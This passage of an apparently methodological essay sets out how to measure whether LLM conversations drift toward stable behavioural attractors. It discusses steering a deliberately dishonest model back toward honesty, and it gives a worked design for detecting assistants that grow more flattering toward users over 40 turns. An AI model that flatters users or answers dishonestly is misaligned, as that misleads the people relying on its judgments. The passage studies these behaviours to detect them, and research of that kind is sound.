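A study of steering is a good example, although it compares a model's layers rather than conversation turns. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt that told it to be dishonest or dismissive. They then steered its activations back towards honesty or compassion, one layer at a time, across all 80 layers. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 100, and an encoder separately measured how similar they were to the model's replies under a good system prompt.

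The judge's honesty scores were highest at about layer 26, and embedding similarity peaked between layers 23 and 26. For compassion, both measures peaked at about layer 29. At the best layers, steering raised honesty from 24 to between 62 and 77, depending on the method, and compassion from 25 to between 71 and 78. The two measures also agreed in a second model, Qwen3.6-27B.

The matching peaks are weaker evidence than they may seem, because steering tends to work best in the middle layers anyway. If two unrelated measures each peaked at a random layer between 20 and 40, the peaks would fall within three layers of each other about 30% of the time. A high correlation across all the layers would be more convincing than a shared peak.

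Both measures may also respond to the same irrelevant feature, such as reply length. When Herbster and colleagues steered strongly towards compassion with their simplest method, replies grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Their chosen settings were milder and avoided this. In Qwen, however, the replies under the good prompt were much longer than the steered ones, so a setting that lengthened the steered replies could raise both their embedding similarity to the good replies and their judge scores. Fluency could have a similar effect, since steering that garbles the text should lower both measures.

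The effect of a shared feature such as length can be estimated. If r is the correlation between the two measures, and a and b are their correlations with length, the correlation that remains after allowing for length is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If both measures have a correlation of 0.7 with reply length, length alone would produce a correlation of 0.49 between them. If the observed correlation is 0.60, controlling for length reduces it to (0.60 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.22. This formula assumes linear relationships. Comparing replies of similar length is a more direct check.

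In a drift study, the turn number is another shared feature. Any two quantities that rise during a conversation will be highly correlated across its turns, even if one is flattery and the other is the number of bullet points. A better test is to compare different conversations at the same turn and see whether those with unusually high judge scores also score unusually high on the second measure.

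A second procedure that uses the same judge isn't an independent measure. Herbster and colleagues also had their judge choose the better of two replies, and the resulting ranking agreed with the judge's earlier scores. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the 0–100 scale, but a judge that favours long replies could favour them in both tasks.

Agreement can confirm that some feature of the replies has changed. It doesn't show whether the change will continue, stop or reverse.

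### Prediction

A measure that captures something about the state should help predict later turns in held-out conversations. The simplest baseline for comparison is the average value at the later turn. A baseline that is harder to beat assumes the next value will equal the current one. In a conversation with a user, the user's latest message is a third baseline, because it may determine most of the reply.

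Comparing the current score with the full transcript helps measure how much predictive information the score loses. A score computed from the transcript can't predict better than an ideal model given the full text, but it can beat an actual model, which may learn poorly from long transcripts when it has few examples. Suppose predicting the average gives a squared error of 1.00, using the current score reduces it to 0.70, and using the full transcript reduces it to 0.40. The score then gives half the improvement that the transcript does. If the transcript reduced the error no further than 0.70, the score could still be a sufficient state for predicting that one quantity.

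A model can predict where a text will end up just by recognising its topic, because texts that begin as philosophy may stay in one region while texts that begin as practical advice stay in another. Kaplanski used a text's position at step 10 to predict which of 12 clusters it would be in near the end. To prevent the model from relying on topic, Kaplanski tested it on kinds of opening that it hadn't seen in training. Only the continuation loop then reached the required accuracy of 70%. Accuracy in the main dialogue was 34%, which should be compared with the accuracy of always choosing the most common cluster. That would do at least as well as choosing at random, which would be right about 8% of the time.

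Good predictions show that the measure isn't only noise, but they don't establish an attractor, because a random walk's position also predicts where it will be a few steps later.

### Different starts, disturbance and return

If conversations have a common attractor, they should reach it from openings that differ in substance. In informal tests with GPT-4o, about 30 self-play conversations from open-ended prompts mostly ended in repeated bullet points about topics like future technology. Conversations that began with a mystical persona reliably ended in mystical prose. The open-ended prompts were too similar to reveal this second ending. Varied starting points can therefore show how far a basin extends.

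To test for a return, the researcher copies a conversation at some turn, inserts text into one copy, and lets both copies continue. Some difference between them will come from random sampling, so the researcher also runs a second undisturbed copy to measure it.

Kaplanski ran this test on the continuation loop, inserting text at step 15 of each 30-step run. The text came from late in a different run of the same loop, so it was a plausible continuation. Each insertion length was tested in 200 runs. Two undisturbed runs with the same opening ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time, which is the baseline to subtract from the rate for disturbed runs.

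| Tokens inserted | Ended in a different cluster from the undisturbed run | Excess over 34.7%, percentage points | Changed cluster at the insertion and stayed in the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 | 3.5% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 | 3.5% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 | 16.0% |

With 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster immediately. Of these, 32 ended in the new cluster, 13 (19%) returned to the old one and 24 ended elsewhere. A strong attractor should have brought back far more than 19%. Whether 19% is more than chance depends on how often runs that reach the new cluster on their own later move to the old one.

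The number of runs that stayed away from their original cluster also depended on how much text the loop kept. The software kept only the last 12,000 characters, so the inserted text disappeared from the model's input within 10 to 15 steps. When Kaplanski kept the whole history, about half of the runs ended outside their original cluster after a 400-token insertion, compared with about 36% under the shorter memory. With 1,500 tokens, the share was 75–80%. Some of the apparent recovery therefore happened because the software deleted the inserted text. That recovery is real for a chatbot that also deletes old text, but it isn't evidence that the model itself pulls conversations back.

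Kaplanski's main measure was an embedding of the last 4,000 characters, including the inserted text, so part of the jump measured immediately after an insertion came from the researcher's own text. With 200-token insertions, the share of runs that jumped and stayed was 13% by this measure and 31% when the embedding covered only the latest output. A disturbance study should measure only the model's own replies, starting with the first one after the insertion.

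In the paraphrasing loop, the inserted text replaced the model's output and became the whole of the next input. Nearly every run then ended in a different cluster, but the update rule guaranteed that displacement. In the loops that replace their text at every step, the share of runs that ended in a different cluster fell to between 12% and 32% when the model saw the inserted text once and its own output remained the next input.

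Irrelevant text had much less effect on the continuation loop. After an off-topic paragraph, 22–26% of runs ended in a different cluster from the undisturbed run. The other runs either came back or were never displaced, so a study has to confirm displacement before it counts returns. In the dialogue, 20 tokens of off-topic text were followed by a different final cluster in 70% of 50 runs. The 34.7% rate can't be subtracted from this figure because it comes from the continuation loop.

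*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) describes a design closer to ordinary conversation, in which Llama 3.1 8B talks to larger models. After 30 undisturbed turns, the researchers insert a contradiction, a change of topic or an irrelevant remark at turns 31, 46, 61, 76 and 91. Each insertion is about 40 words long, so length can't explain why one kind has more effect than another. The 15-turn gaps allow time for recovery, but the later insertions follow earlier ones in the same conversation, so the five responses aren't independent repetitions.

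A random walk can also produce an apparent recovery. Suppose each copy of a conversation follows a random walk with a similarity of 0.95 between successive replies, and a disturbance reduces the similarity between two copies to 0.5. After k more turns, the expected similarity is 0.95^(2k) between two undisturbed copies and 0.5 × 0.95^(2k) between a disturbed copy and an undisturbed one.

| Turns since the disturbance | Similarity of two undisturbed copies | Similarity of a disturbed and an undisturbed copy | Gap |
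|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The gap almost disappears because the undisturbed copies also move apart, although the disturbed copy never comes back. If it were really returning, its similarity to the undisturbed copies would rise after the disturbance, which doesn't happen on average in this random walk.

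The return should also appear in a measure that the researcher didn't use to define the attractor. If embeddings define the region, a judge's ratings or a simple behavioural test can show whether the conversation has regained its earlier character. Without this check, the apparent return may only mean that the inserted vocabulary has dropped out of the replies.

The model may return clearly to its old topic after an insertion just because the earlier turns are still in the transcript. Evidence of an attractor shared by many conversations requires disturbed conversations to move to the common region even when their own earlier turns were outside it.

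### A worked design: flattery over 40 turns

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an assistant becomes more flattering over 40 turns and whether it settles at a flattering level. A turn is one user message and one reply. The state is the full transcript, the system prompt, the temperature and any hidden reasoning that the software passes on. All 40 turns should fit in the context window so that nothing gets deleted. A second model plays the user in 100 conversations about everyday work and writing, with varied openings. Its instructions stay the same throughout, and its state is also part of the system.

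The main measure, flattery, needs no judge. The researcher prepares eight mediocre short texts. At turns 1, 10, 20, 30 and 40, the researcher copies the conversation and adds a request to mark a text out of 10. The user claims to have written the text in half the copies and says a stranger wrote it in the other half. The researcher then discards the copies, as in ContextEcho. Flattery is the mark for the user's text minus the mark for the same text when a stranger is said to have written it. If the assistant gives 7 in the first case and 5.5 in the second, flattery is 1.5. An assistant that becomes more generous to everyone does not get a higher score.

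Drift is flattery at turn 40 minus flattery at turn 1 of the same conversation. With two replies for each text and each claimed author, every measurement uses 16 pairs of marks. If marks for the same request vary with a standard deviation of 1, the error in one conversation's drift is about 0.5, which contributes an error of about 0.05 to the average over 100 conversations. If the true drift also differs between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total error in the average is about 0.07, and an average rise of 0.3 would be easy to detect. Adding conversations reduces both sources of error, while adding replies per conversation reduces only the error from variation in marks.

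For an independent measure, the researcher asks for comments instead of a mark in other copies of the conversation. A judge model reads the text and the first 100 words of each comment, without seeing the turn number, and rates how much undeserved praise the comment contains. Cutting every comment to the same length prevents longer replies from raising the score. The researcher can also check whether flattery at turn 20 predicts flattery at turn 40 in held-out conversations better than the average does.

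Two null conditions test how the conversation history affects flattery. The first replaces the history with an unrelated factual conversation of the same length. The second keeps the user's messages but replaces each of the assistant's earlier replies with a single-turn answer to the same message. If flattery still rises in the second condition, the assistant's own earlier flattery isn't needed to explain the rise.

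After turn 20, the researcher disturbs each conversation by adding a different exchange to each of three copies. In the first, the assistant reviews a piece of the user's writing bluntly but fairly. In the second, it gives a gushing review. The third exchange is about the weather and is the same length. None of the exchanges includes an instruction about future reviews. The researcher measures flattery at turn 21, to confirm that the reviews had an effect, and again at turns 25, 30 and 40. The researcher then repeats the procedure on a smaller set of conversations with a different system prompt and with a user who can leave.

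| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Flattery doesn't rise, and the error is small enough to exclude a rise of 0.3 | No substantial drift with these users and texts |
| It rises equally after the unrelated history | The length of the context is enough to explain the rise |
| It rises with the real history, and equally when single-turn answers replace the assistant's replies | The user's messages drive the rise |
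| It rises clearly more when the assistant's own replies stay in the history | Earlier replies contribute to later flattery |
| After the blunt and gushing reviews, flattery stays displaced | No sign of an attractor within 20 turns |
| Both groups return to the level of the weather group, which is steady | Good evidence of an attractor in flattery over this period |
| The blunt group catches up, but all three groups are still rising at turn 40 | Flattery recovers from criticism but hasn't settled |
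| Marks rise but the judge's ratings don't, or the reverse | The drift is specific to one form of flattery, or one measure is faulty |

In the last case, people who don't know the turn numbers can rate a sample of the comments for flattery. If their ratings rise with the marks, the judge is probably missing the flattery. If their ratings stay flat, the assistant may be inflating its marks without praising the writing more warmly, and the researcher should report the drift as a change in marks.
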